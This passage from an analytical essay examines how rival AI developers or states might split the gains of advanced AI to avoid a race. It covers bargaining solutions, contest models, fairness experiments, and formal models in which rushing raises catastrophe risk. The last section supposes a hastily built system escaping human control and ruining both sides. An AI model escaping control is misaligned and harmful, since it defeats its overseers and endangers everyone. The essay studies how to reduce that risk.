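The proportional and Nash shares are close in both columns, partly because of how the Nash solution works with logarithmic utility. It divides the prize in inverse proportion to the parties' gains in utility. What a party can gain from a deal depends mainly on its chance of losing the race, which is the other party's chance of winning. The Nash share therefore moves closer to the odds as the gap between winning and losing grows. In Forethought's model, the Nash share is 59% for a leader with a 60% chance of winning and 88% for a leader with a 90% chance. With square-root utility, dividing the surplus equally in units of the prize gives exactly the proportional share at any odds, as long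 as the loser gets nothing.

This agreement may not hold if the parties have different attitudes to risk. If the leader's utility is linear and the laggard's is still logarithmic, the Nash solution gives the leader about 96%. A party that fears losing gets worse terms, so each has a reason to appear less worried than it is. The proportional rule ignores these attitudes, which could be a merit or a defect depending on whether one thinks a party's fear of losing should reduce its share.

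### Why no axiom settles the choice

Nash derived the solution from four conditions, or axioms. No other available deal should make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. The scale used to measure a party's utility should not affect which deal the parties choose. And if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash proved that only one solution satisfies all four conditions.

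According to *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010), a survey of the field, Nash's solution had a central role until the mid-1970s, when the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions seriously challenged it. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence condition with monotonicity, which requires, roughly, that a party not end up worse off when new possibilities open up in its favour. Rachmilevitch notes that among solutions that meet the three less controversial conditions (in a slightly weaker form), only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity, so none satisfies both.

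Suppose the leader's legislature forbids any deal that gives the leader less than 60%. Both solutions already gave the leader more than that. The leader's Nash share stays at 78.5%, but its Kalai–Smorodinsky share rises from 74% to about 81% because the most the laggard can hope for is now lower. A supporter of Nash might object that this encourages parties to announce red lines. A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky could reply that what a party gets should depend partly on what it might reasonably have hoped for.

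The egalitarian solution satisfies both independence and monotonicity, but it requires comparing one party's utility with another's. Doubling every number on the leader's utility scale changes none of the leader's choices, yet it lowers the leader's egalitarian share from 99.6% to 97.6%. No obvious fact about two governments could determine which scale is right. Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, characterise all three solutions by how they respond when the set of possible deals shrinks or grows. Such work clarifies what a negotiator commits to by adopting a solution, but it can't show that rejecting the commitment is a mistake.

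In practice each party will probably prefer the axioms that favour it. This is a reason to value a rule that both sides can state in a sentence, or that an outsider can propose. An experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) gives some support to using an outside proposal. When players made their own demands, conflict was more likely the more unequal their fighting strength, but when the division came from outside, the likelihood of conflict did not depend on the balance of strength.

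### A share tied to the odds rewards racing

The analysis so far has treated the odds as fixed, but the parties can improve their odds by spending more on chips and researchers. Because better odds mean a larger share under the proportional rule, the rule gives all parties a reason to race until they reach a deal.

A standard model of contests shows how strong this reason can be. Two parties spend *x* and *y* on a prize worth *V*, and the first wins with probability *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). If it doesn't mind risk, it maximises

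*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

An extra unit of spending raises the first term by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², so the party keeps spending until that quantity falls to 1. When both parties do this, each spends *V*/4, so together they use up half the prize and their odds are still even.

Now suppose the parties have agreed to share the prize according to the odds on the day they sign. The first party's payoff is again *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*, except that the first term is now a certain share instead of an average. Spending is therefore the same too. On a prize of 10,000 units, each party would spend 2,500 before signing. If one party can make progress more cheaply, so that the odds settle at 80 to 20, each spends *p*(1 − *p*) of the prize, or 16%. This is less wasteful, but together they still spend almost a third of the prize.

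The model probably overstates the loss because it treats all spending as waste, whereas AI research also produces useful technology. It also assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, which would give them little reason to make a deal at all. Dickson (2018) points out in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* that contests for a share and contests for the whole prize are equivalent only when utility is linear.

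However, risk aversion doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Alice and Bob, who have $10 each and logarithmic utility, can buy better odds before the toss. If the winner keeps the prize, each spends about $2.24. If they have agreed to share by the odds, each spends $2.50. Money spent on a gamble hurts most when the gambler loses, which discourages spending, and sharing removes that deterrent. Other assumptions give different results. In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2017) model parties that compete for shares of a prize of uncertain size, which fairly describes the gains from AI. These parties generally spend less if they are more risk-averse or if the prize is riskier. In *Risk-Averse Rent Seeking with Shared Rents*, Long and Vousden (1987) found that a larger prize can even reduce each player's effort if the players are risk-averse enough.

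In the laboratory, sharing the prize seems to reduce effort a little. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had 144 students compete in pairs for a prize worth 100 units of experimental money. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100, at a cost that rose with the square of the effort, and a random number then raised or lowered their performance. Performance determined the chance of winning the whole prize in some rounds and the share received in others. Theory predicts the same effort under both rules, 34.6 when luck matters less and 31.1 when it matters more.

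| | Predicted effort | Average effort, chance of the whole prize | Average effort, shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less luck | 34.6 | 51.3 | 45.2 |
| More luck | 31.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

Sharing the prize cut effort by around a tenth, but the students still put in about a third more effort than the theory predicts. One reason may be that people like to win. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero, nearly 60% of the students still paid to compete. A government might feel the same about beating a rival, though the behavior of students playing for a few dollars is weak evidence of that.

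The choice of rule affects how much the parties race. Anbarci and colleagues model two parties that divide their resources between guns and production, then bargain over land, knowing that guns would decide a fight. When the parties are alike, they buy the most guns under the egalitarian solution (which the article calls "split-the-surplus"), fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Under the egalitarian solution, buying a gun shrinks the surplus for both parties but increases only the buyer's claim. The parties divide the land evenly under all three rules, so both are best off under equal sacrifice, where they buy the fewest guns.

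*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) derives the egalitarian solution partly from the condition that a party's payoff must strictly increase whenever its fallback improves. If the fallback is the expected result of racing, this condition rewards progress in the race and so gives each party an incentive to pursue it.

In Forethought's model, a country that raises its win probability from 50% to 51% increases its share of the prize by 4.6 percentage points under the egalitarian solution, 1 point under the proportional rule, about 0.7 points under Kalai–Smorodinsky and only 0.05 points under equal sacrifice. This ranking can change when the parties are unequal. At 80%, an extra point of win probability adds just 0.07 points to the leader's share under the egalitarian solution, because the leader already has nearly everything. Anbarci and colleagues likewise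 found that when the parties differ greatly, there may be no rule that is best for both.

The choice of rule also matters in later work. In *Bargaining versus Fighting*, Skaperdas (2006) argues that division rules and bargaining norms have real economic effects when the parties can spend resources on enforcement. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* adds trade between the parties to the model. If the gains from trade are large, the equal sacrifice solution, the egalitarian solution, or both can support peace with no arming, while the Nash solution always leads to some arming.

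### Shares that racing cannot change

One reply is to use the odds from a past date, such as the start of the year, because nothing a party spends now can change them. In Forethought's model, a leader that had an 80% chance on that date would still accept 80% of the prize until its current chance exceeded about 98%. With square-root utility, the limit is about 89%. The parties would have to agree on what their odds used to be, which could be as hard as agreeing on what they are now. And if they expect negotiators to choose a past date, they have a reason to race before it is chosen.

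An even split doesn't require anyone to estimate the odds. As described earlier, a leader refuses an even split if its chance of winning is above about 92% with logarithmic utility, or about 71% with square-root utility. Near either threshold, the incentive to race could be very strong, because a leader that passes it can credibly reject an even split and demand better terms.

Shares could also follow population, which no country can increase by buying chips. Many people would find this morally attractive because it treats the gains as belonging to individuals rather than governments. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the United States would get only about a fifth of the prize. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning the race, it would barely accept this under logarithmic utility, where the smallest share it would take is 16%. Under square-root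 utility, that minimum is 64%, so it would refuse.

All three replies depend on a wide bargaining range. If the parties are very risk-averse, they can agree on a division that has little to do with the odds and so remove most of the reason to race for a better share. If they are only slightly risk-averse, the leader will insist on a share close to its win probability, and any division both sides accept will reward racing. Powell's argument about stability also counts against ignoring the odds, since a division far from the balance of power leaves somebody dissatisfied.

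Signing early helps under any rule the parties choose, because it shortens the period in which a party can improve its terms by racing. The parties could fix the shares first and settle the details of payment later. Once the shares are fixed, a party that expects the other to honour the deal cannot increase its share by making further progress.

### Three or more parties

The proportional rule extends easily to more than two developers. If three have win probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, those are their shares, and each prefers its share to the gamble if it is risk-averse. The rule also gives developers no reason to merge or split just to get a larger share, since their combined share stays the same unless their joint odds change. Under equal shares, a company could get more by spinning off a subsidiary as a separate party.

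A merger could improve the developers' joint odds. If pooling their computing power would give the two weaker developers a 60% chance of winning, for example, they could reasonably refuse a combined share of 50%. Powell acknowledges that a model with two states can't capture this. Some balance-of-power theorists think the most important factor is how many coalitions could form to block a bid for dominance.

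An agreement also has to work when some parties stay outside it. If the developers with 50% and 30% sign and then slow down, the third developer's chance of winning rises above 20%. The agreement insures the two signatories against losing to each other but not against losing to the outsider, which can now ask for a larger share in return for joining. Forethought makes a related point about collective deals between individuals, in which anyone can hold out for better terms and coordination gets harder as the number of people grows.

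New entrants may be a more serious problem. A developer with a 2% chance of winning Forethought's race would value that chance at only about 1.2 units, too little to justify building data centres. Under the proportional rule, the same chance would entitle it to 200 units. A developer with no realistic hope of winning could therefore enter just to collect a share. In the contest model, *n* identical, risk-neutral parties spend a total of (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is half with two parties, two-thirds with three and 90% with ten.

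An earlier experiment suggests that shared prizes do attract weaker competitors. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) asked students to add up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes. Students saw how their three opponents had scored when paid a fixed rate per correct answer, then chose either to work at that rate or to enter a four-person contest for $20. In some rounds the best performer took the $20, and in others the four shared it in proportion to their correct answers. More students entered when the prize was shared, and total achievement was higher. The difference came mainly from weaker students, who tended to stay out of winner-takes-all contests when they faced a strong opponent.

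Cason and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a sponsor of innovation usually wants many people to try. It is a serious drawback for parties hoping to calm an AI race. They could restrict the deal to a closed list of developers that were already in the race on some past date, or require a minimum win probability. A minimum would encourage small developers to race until they reached it. A closed list would remove the incentive to enter just to get a share, but an excluded developer that became a real contender would owe the signatories nothing if it won.

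## Fairness norms and how people bargain from unequal strength

When many divisions would leave both parties better off than racing, each party's best demand depends on what it expects the other to accept. If the leader is sure that the laggard will hold out for 30% of the prize, it does best to concede 30%, but if it is sure that the laggard will settle for 5%, it does best to offer only 5%. Either expectation produces a deal if both sides share it.

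The Schelling points mentioned earlier, also called focal points, can settle the matter. They are named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who reported in 1960 that he had asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only special merit of these answers was that each person could expect others to think of them.

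Equal shares stand out in the same way, and shares that match each party's odds of winning might too. Galeotti et al. (2018) quote the game theorist Roger Myerson's view that equity and efficiency may determine which outcome is focal, with or without an arbitrator. A fairness norm can therefore help two parties who don't care about fairness, as long as each expects the other to follow it.

### Refusing unfair offers

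A focal point is fragile if one side can make a final offer. Suppose the prize is 100 units, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, both sides have square-root utility, and both regard an 80–20 split as fair. If the leader knows that the laggard will accept anything better than racing, it will offer barely more than 4 units. The laggard can protect itself with a policy of refusing unfair offers often enough that the leader gains nothing by making them.

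In the simplest case, a refusal leaves the leader with nothing and the leader cares only about its average result. Suppose the leader offers the laggard 10 units and tries to keep 90. If the laggard accepts with probability *q*, the leader expects 90*q*. To make this offer worse for the leader than the fair split of 80 and 20, the laggard sets *q* just below 80/90, or about 89%. The leader then expects slightly less than 80, so it would have done better to offer 20.

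If the laggard refuses an offer in a race, the leader can still race, which gives it an expected utility of 8. It would get 8.94 from a fair 80 units and 9.49 from 90. To make demanding 90 worse for the leader than taking the fair 80, the laggard must accept that demand with a probability *q* that keeps 9.49*q* + 8(1 − *q*) below 8.94, so it can accept only about 64% of the time.

| Offer to the laggard | Acceptance limit if refusal leaves the leader nothing | Acceptance limit if refusal means racing |
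|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94% | 77% |
| 10 | 89% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 54% |

If the laggard refuses unfair offers only some of the time, small disagreements rarely destroy the deal. An offer of 19 instead of 20 would nearly always succeed. How often the laggard must refuse depends on how much the leader fears racing. A leader that doesn't mind risk already expects 80 units from the race, so any chance of acceptance makes a low offer worth trying, and the laggard has to refuse every time. In Forethought's model with logarithmic utility, refusing about 7% of the time is enough to deter offers of a tenth of the prize.

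Refusing a low offer hurts the laggard too. In the square-root example, it gives up a certain 10 units for a gamble it values at 4. A policy of refusing helps the laggard only if the leader believes beforehand that the laggard will follow it, and once the leader makes a low offer, the laggard will be tempted to accept. Anger might keep human negotiators to the policy, and so might a legislature that has to ratify the deal.

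### Disagreement about what is fair

A more serious weakness of the policy is that it requires both sides to agree on what is fair. Suppose the leader thinks shares should match the odds of winning and offers 20 units, but the laggard believes in equal shares. In the simplest version of the calculation, the laggard accepts with a probability just below 50/80, or 62.5%, so an offer the leader considers fair leads to no deal more than a third of the time.

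The result is worse with square-root utility. The leader prefers racing to accepting half the prize, so no rate of refusal can persuade it to offer half. A laggard that follows the policy consistently will refuse 20 units every time, and the two will race even though both would have preferred an 80–20 split. With logarithmic utility, the laggard would refuse about 29% of the time.

The two sides can sincerely favor different principles of fairness. The leader can point to its investment and its odds of winning, and the laggard can point out that its citizens count as much as anyone else's. Each also has an obvious motive to believe in the principle that gives it more. Economists have studied versions of this problem in the laboratory for decades to see whether people in such positions converge on one norm.

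### What people refuse

The best-known experiment is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but responders often refuse offers below about 20%. Proposers commonly offer between 40% and 50% of the sum. Researchers have repeated the game many times with broadly similar results.

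Refusals also depend on whether the stronger position seems deserved. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) cites a 1994 experiment by Hoffman and colleagues in which players could earn the right to make the offer. Proposers who had earned it offered less, and responders refused less often. A leader in an AI race will probably claim to have earned its lead, but a laggard may well attribute it to export controls or stolen research.

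In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's own experiment, rejecting an offer leads to a fight instead of leaving both players with nothing, as it does in the ultimatum game. This makes the experiment more like a race. They recruited 104 students at an American university, 36 of whom bargained over binding side payments. In each of 30 rounds, one player could offer to pay the other to give up their claim to a prize of 60 units. If the other refused, the two players, who had equal strength, both spent money on a lottery for the prize.

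In theory, each player should expect 15 units from the fight, so the proposer should offer 15 and keep 45. The average offer was 26.2 units, and responders refused 32.5% of offers. The average refused offer was 23.3 units, although players who fought in this treatment earned only about 3.5 on average. When a deal succeeded, proposers kept slightly more than half, far less than the predicted 45 units. Both players were equally strong in the fight, so the experiment can't show whether unequal strength makes bargaining more likely to fail.

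These responders behaved much like a party with a policy of refusing unfair offers. They accepted 17% of offers below 20 units, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. If we take the middle of each band, a proposer could expect to keep about 8.5 units by offering 10, nearly 21 by offering 30, and only 10 by offering 50. The refusals therefore made a roughly even offer the most profitable. But responders refused low offers much more often than necessary. If 30 units is the fair share, accepting an offer of 10 just under 60% of the time would have deterred it.

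### Whether a better fallback brings a better deal

In a race, the leader's bargaining strength comes from its fallback, which is the value it places on racing without a deal. Under the Nash solution and similar rules, any improvement in a party's fallback raises its share. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested a different prediction, that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would leave to take it. Their results fit this prediction better than the conventional one.

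The two approaches give different results for a race. Suppose two equally patient parties would divide the prize evenly if neither could walk away. With logarithmic utility, the leader values racing at only 16% of the prize, so its threat to leave isn't credible and it gets half. With square-root utility, it values racing at 64% of the prize, so the threat is credible and the leader gets 64%, just enough to keep it from racing. In both cases the laggard does better than it would under the proportional rule.

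Racing may not be an outside option in this sense. A seller who goes to another buyer ends the first negotiation, but two AI developers can keep racing while they talk. If each month of talks widens the leader's advantage, the leader can gain from delay, so its strength would affect the terms even if it would never leave the talks.

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich let people earn their fallbacks, the amounts they would receive without a deal. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half the prize, so that person would have done better with no deal than with an even split. People still exploited a strong position less than theory predicts. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, 32% of pairs who made simultaneous demands failed to agree, and most demands stayed close to an even split.

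### Unequal strength and the rate of failure

*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) reports the experiment closest to bargaining before a race, the one on outside proposals mentioned earlier. In it, 288 students in Munich competed in 30 rounds, each with a new randomly chosen partner, for a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. If a pair couldn't agree on how to divide the prize, they fought by buying chances in a lottery, and the stronger player paid less for each chance.

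In half of the sessions, the two players paid 4 and 5 points per chance, which in theory gives the stronger player a 56% probability of winning. In the other half they paid 2 and 7 points, which raises that probability to 78%. Some students could only accept or refuse a proposed division that gave each player a share equal to its theoretical probability of winning, which was in effect a test of the proportional rule. Other students each named the share they wanted, and fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize. In a further treatment, another 144 students made their own demands after seeing the proportional division as a suggestion.

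| How the players bargained | Pairs that fought, nearly equal strength | Pairs that fought, very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse shares that follow the odds | 34% | 36% |
| Make their own demands | 27% | 53% |
| Make their own demands after seeing a suggested division | 32% | 51% |

Unequal strength doubled the rate at which bargaining failed, but only when students made their own demands. One reason is that students of nearly equal strength could agree on an even split, as 46% of those pairs did. Fewer than 1% of the very unequal pairs split evenly, and no other division became common among them instead.

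The suggested division was meant to supply a focal point, but it made no significant difference. This counts against the hope that a well-publicised fair rule would be enough to coordinate the parties. Outside proposals worked better for unequal players when each player only had to accept or reject them. For governments, this would mean asking a third party to draft a single text for both to accept or refuse, instead of having each announce its own terms.

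The stronger player usually got more, but less than its odds of winning would imply. When very unequal players made their own demands and settled peacefully, the stronger player received 57% of the prize on average and the weaker player 32%, with the rest left unclaimed. Stronger players who fought got about 58% after their costs, while weaker players who fought got almost nothing. On average, the weaker player therefore received the entire gain from avoiding a fight.

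Herbst and colleagues also changed the proposed division without changing the players' strength, which shows who objects to what.

| Theoretical odds | Proposed shares | Stronger player refused | Weaker player refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56–44 | 50–50 | 35% | 8% |
| 56–44 | 56–44 | 9% | 30% |
| 56–44 | 78–22 | 3% | 62% |
| 78–22 | 56–44 | 45% | 8% |
| 78–22 | 78–22 | 9% | 33% |

Stronger players accept shares that follow the odds, but about a third of weaker players refuse them. An even split is no safer, because about a third of stronger players refuse it, even when the two players are nearly equal in strength. Some of them objected to getting a single point less than their partner.

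Herbst and colleagues suggest that some students thought a fair split was an equal one, while others thought it should recognize their strength. A proposal that follows the odds fails whenever the weaker player wants equality, and an even proposal fails whenever the stronger player wants recognition. If the players make their own demands, these ideas clash only when the weaker player wants equality and the stronger player also wants recognition. The refusal rates imply that this should happen in about one pair in ten, but 27% of nearly equal pairs fought. Different norms can explain why near-equals did better when they made their own demands, but they don't explain most of the fights.

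Other experiments that Herbst and colleagues cite had mixed results. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that conflict between equally strong players rose from 24% to 55% when the proposed shares were 70–30 instead of even, although the players had just won a fight as allies. Unequal power had no clear relationship with early agreement in a game where players took turns making offers and a lottery settled any dispute. In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, players could talk freely and knew what winning was worth to each of them, yet they still failed to agree in 17% of cases. Unequal strength probably hinders agreement most when the players have no simple procedure for combining their demands.

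### Spite and the rival's share

Money alone hardly explains why weaker players refused. A student with a 22% chance of winning could have had 122 points for certain, whereas fighting was worth about 27 points in theory and much less in practice. Herbst and colleagues point out that a weaker player who accepts is certain to finish behind, but one who fights might finish ahead. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the "desperado effect". An animal that always yields to stronger rivals never wins, so it may risk little by fighting.

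In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment, the students who made the lowest offers as proposers also tended to refuse more offers as responders, which suggests that some people simply like to fight. They mention the pleasure of winning as one explanation, along with a dislike of unequal results and resentment of a partner who exploits an unearned advantage. The experiment can't separate these motives, and each would call for a different remedy. For example, a laggard that resents an unearned advantage might accept the same share if a neutral mediator proposed it, but one that wants to win would not.

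A participant in a forum debate about racing AI companies suggested much more hostile preferences. On this account, leaders in bitter conflicts may rank their own victory first, the rival's defeat second and a compromise last. They would be so repelled by contributing to an enemy's happiness that they would rather destroy the enemy or be destroyed. The participant admitted that this picture might be too cynical, and thought the current heads of the major AI companies might still be open to a deal. Trump's talk of one winner and one loser would fit this ranking, but it could equally be a prediction.

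A milder form of rivalry is probably more common, and Fearon's model of war can show what it does. Suppose each side values its own result minus *k* times its rival's result. If *k* is 0, a side cares only about itself, and if *k* is 1, it cares as much about the rival's loss as about its own gain. With the same notation as before, both sides prefer a deal if A's share *x* satisfies

*p* − (*c*_A − *kc*_B)/(1 + *k*) < *x* < *p* + (*c*_B − *kc*_A)/(1 + *k*)

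In the earlier example with odds of 80 to 20, the range of 70% to 90% shrinks to between 77% and 83% when *k* is 0.5. When *k* reaches 1, no division is better for both sides than fighting. Each side treats the damage to its rival as compensation for the damage to itself, so it has less reason to avoid the fight. In this model, moderate rivalry makes it more important for shares to follow the odds, because a division that matches the odds is the last to remain acceptable. The model leaves out risk aversion, which could widen the range again.

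In theory, this attitude should be more common when there are few competitors. With two parties, a party's relative position improves as much when its rival loses a unit as when it gains one itself. With eleven parties, one rival's loss of a unit lowers the average of the other ten by only a tenth of a unit. Konrad and Morath (2015) model small groups of players, such as countries in one region, and ask which preferences would survive evolutionary competition. They find that players with those preferences choose violence over some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interest would lead them to accept. Stronger players still get more in the divisions that remain acceptable.

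This model describes what competition would select for, not how governments rank outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms-control treaties during the Cold War, which would be hard to explain if each had valued the other's loss as highly as its own gain. But Taliaferro's work on great powers, discussed earlier, suggests that some take large risks to avoid losing relative power or prestige. Herbst and colleagues add that national leaders may care about relative standing because they face re-election or competition at home. A leader could then refuse a deal that would benefit the country because an opponent would portray it as surrender.

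### How far the experiments apply to states and firms

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Kimbrough and Sheremeta's prize was worth $2 a round, and a student in the weaker position in Munich who refused 122 points gave up less than €3, so it cost little to express anger or a principle. A state that refuses a fifth of the future's resources gives up far more, so a refusal rate of a third is probably too high an estimate for a laggard that understands the offer. But leaders who refuse a deal don't bear most of the losses themselves, so larger stakes may reduce refusals less than one would expect.

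Other differences suggest that the experiments could understate refusals. Herbst and colleagues assigned the stronger role at random in each round, so a student who accepted a small share could expect a large one soon. A laggard in an AI race can't expect that. The students also learned from experience over 30 rounds, and weaker players' refusals fell to about 20% in later rounds. There may be only one race to decide who controls advanced AI, in which case negotiators couldn't learn from earlier rounds.

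A founder with voting control can act on a personal rivalry much as a student in an experiment can, but a chief executive who turned down a valuable agreement out of spite would have to explain it to the board. In a government, advisers and ratification can check a leader's spite, but they also give more people the chance to reject a deal as unfair. Experiments with individual students can't show which effect is larger.

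We can therefore learn very little about a negotiation between Washington and Beijing, or between two AI companies, from the failure rates themselves. The differences between treatments are more informative, because the students faced similar incentives whether they made demands or answered a proposal. These differences suggest that a leader and a laggard would do better with a proposal they can only accept or refuse than with rival opening demands. The proposal would still have to reflect the parties' relative strength. The players in Munich knew exactly what each chance cost them both, but whoever drafted terms for an AI race would have no such figures.

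## How the risk of disaster changes what each side will accept

If two AI developers fail to agree, they may cut corners to get ahead of each other, and a system built in a hurry could escape human control and ruin both. The students in Munich had only a few euros at stake. The danger of a shared disaster gives developers a second reason to make a deal, separate from risk aversion, and it applies even if their utility is linear.

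Suppose the prize is 10,000 units, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. With linear utility, the leader values the race at 7,200 units and the laggard at 1,800. If a deal would remove the danger, the surplus is 1,000 units, and both sides prefer any division that gives the leader between 72% and 82% to racing. If a disaster would be worse than getting nothing, and cost each side 10,000 units, the range widens to between 62% and 92%.

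More generally, let *d* be the chance of disaster and *D* its cost to each side, as a fraction of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal if the leader's share *x* satisfies

*p*(1 − *d*) − *dD* < *x* < *p* + *d*(1 − *p*) + *dD*

The width of this range is *d*(1 + 2*D*), whatever each side's odds of winning. Even a leader with a 99% chance, which has little need to insure against losing, gains as much as anyone from avoiding a disaster. Because a disaster destroys the prize, the expected loss from it grows with the stakes, unlike the ordinary costs of racing.

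A contract that only divides the profits doesn't remove the danger if both sides keep rushing. The surplus from avoiding disaster exists only if the deal makes development safer, so formal models of AI races focus on when each side would choose to be careful.

### Caution as a way to lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formalise this choice. In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. With probability *s*, the AI works and the winner gets a utility of 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

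Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The laggard's expected utility would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

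In these equations, enmity is the gap between winning and losing. A promise to share the prize also narrows this gap, but it leaves the winner with less. If the winner gives the loser a fraction *S* of the prize, then by the same reasoning the leader's safety is Δ(1 − *S*)/(1 − 2*S*). With a lead of 0.2, giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises safety from 0.2 to 0.3, and giving it a third raises safety to 0.4. The leader becomes completely safe when the loser's share reaches about 44%.

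Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows the capabilities and 67% if everybody does. This is a problem for the proportional rule, because the parties have to measure their odds of winning before they can share in proportion to them, and that knowledge may make the race more dangerous if the talks then fail.

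### When each side would slow down

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model of two equal countries, each of which either accelerates or keeps to a safer baseline. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of *c*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first.

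Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual caution is stable as long as each trusts the other to be careful. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing and *x* is 0.2, so accelerating gains 30. If the winner has to pay the loser 25, the gain falls to 15. For any shared cost *c* between 15 and 30, this payment removes the prisoner's dilemma and makes mutual caution stable, provided the countries trust each other to be careful.

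To see how unequal odds change this, one can turn to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who model two states developing superintelligence. Four quantities matter:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It gives the leader a win probability of *P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)) when both sides behave alike. Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and σ is uncertainty about the technology.
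- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control *C* is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
- The safety level *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

In this model, a side that "pauses" develops AI more slowly but with perfect safety, and one side still wins in the end. If only one side races, it gets a boost *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. When σ is 0.1, a leader with an 80% chance of winning raises it to about 95% by racing while the laggard pauses, and lowers it to 47% by pausing while the laggard races.

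The leader's threshold for pausing follows from a comparison. Suppose the laggard pauses, and let *P*ᴿ be the leader's chance of winning if it races. Racing raises that chance by *P*ᴿ − *P*, and winning instead of losing is worth *W*. But each time the leader wins by racing, it runs a risk of 1 − *s* of losing the value of the win and suffering *C* as well. It should therefore pause if

*P*ᴿ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W*(*P*ᴿ − *P*)

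Putting in the formula for *P*ᴿ and solving for *C* gives

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*b*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

This matches the final formula in the paper's appendix, where a stray symbol in an earlier line doesn't affect the result. Replacing 1 − *P* with *P* gives the laggard's threshold, which is much higher because a party that will probably lose anyway has more to gain by racing and less to lose in a disaster.

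The table shows how large *C* has to be before each side pauses, when the odds are 80 to 20 and σ is 0.1.

| | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 | *W* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard does | 0.04 | Any *C* | Any *C* |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 2.95 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader does | 3.14 | 1.90 | 1.07 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 14.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

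Roussel and colleagues identify four possible outcomes. In "preemption", both sides race. In "safe harmony", both pause. In "trust", both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In "subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

The outcome depends on the odds. When they are even and the winner takes everything, both sides race if *C* is below about 1.6, the outcome depends on trust up to about 8.9, and both pause above that. At 80 to 20, there is no range in which the outcome depends on trust. Both sides race until *C* reaches 2.95, subversion occurs between 2.95 and 3.14, and both pause above that. At 90 to 10, subversion occurs from 0.97 to 3.66. A leader that is far ahead can accept slowing down, but the laggard can then exploit its caution.

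Compensating the loser amounts to lowering *W*, and every threshold plus one falls in proportion to it. The model slightly overstates the effect of compensation, because a lower *W* helps the loser without taking anything from the winner. If the winner hands over 15% of the prize, the gap between winning and losing falls to 0.7, but the laggard's threshold at 80 to 20 falls to about 2.05 rather than the model's 1.90.

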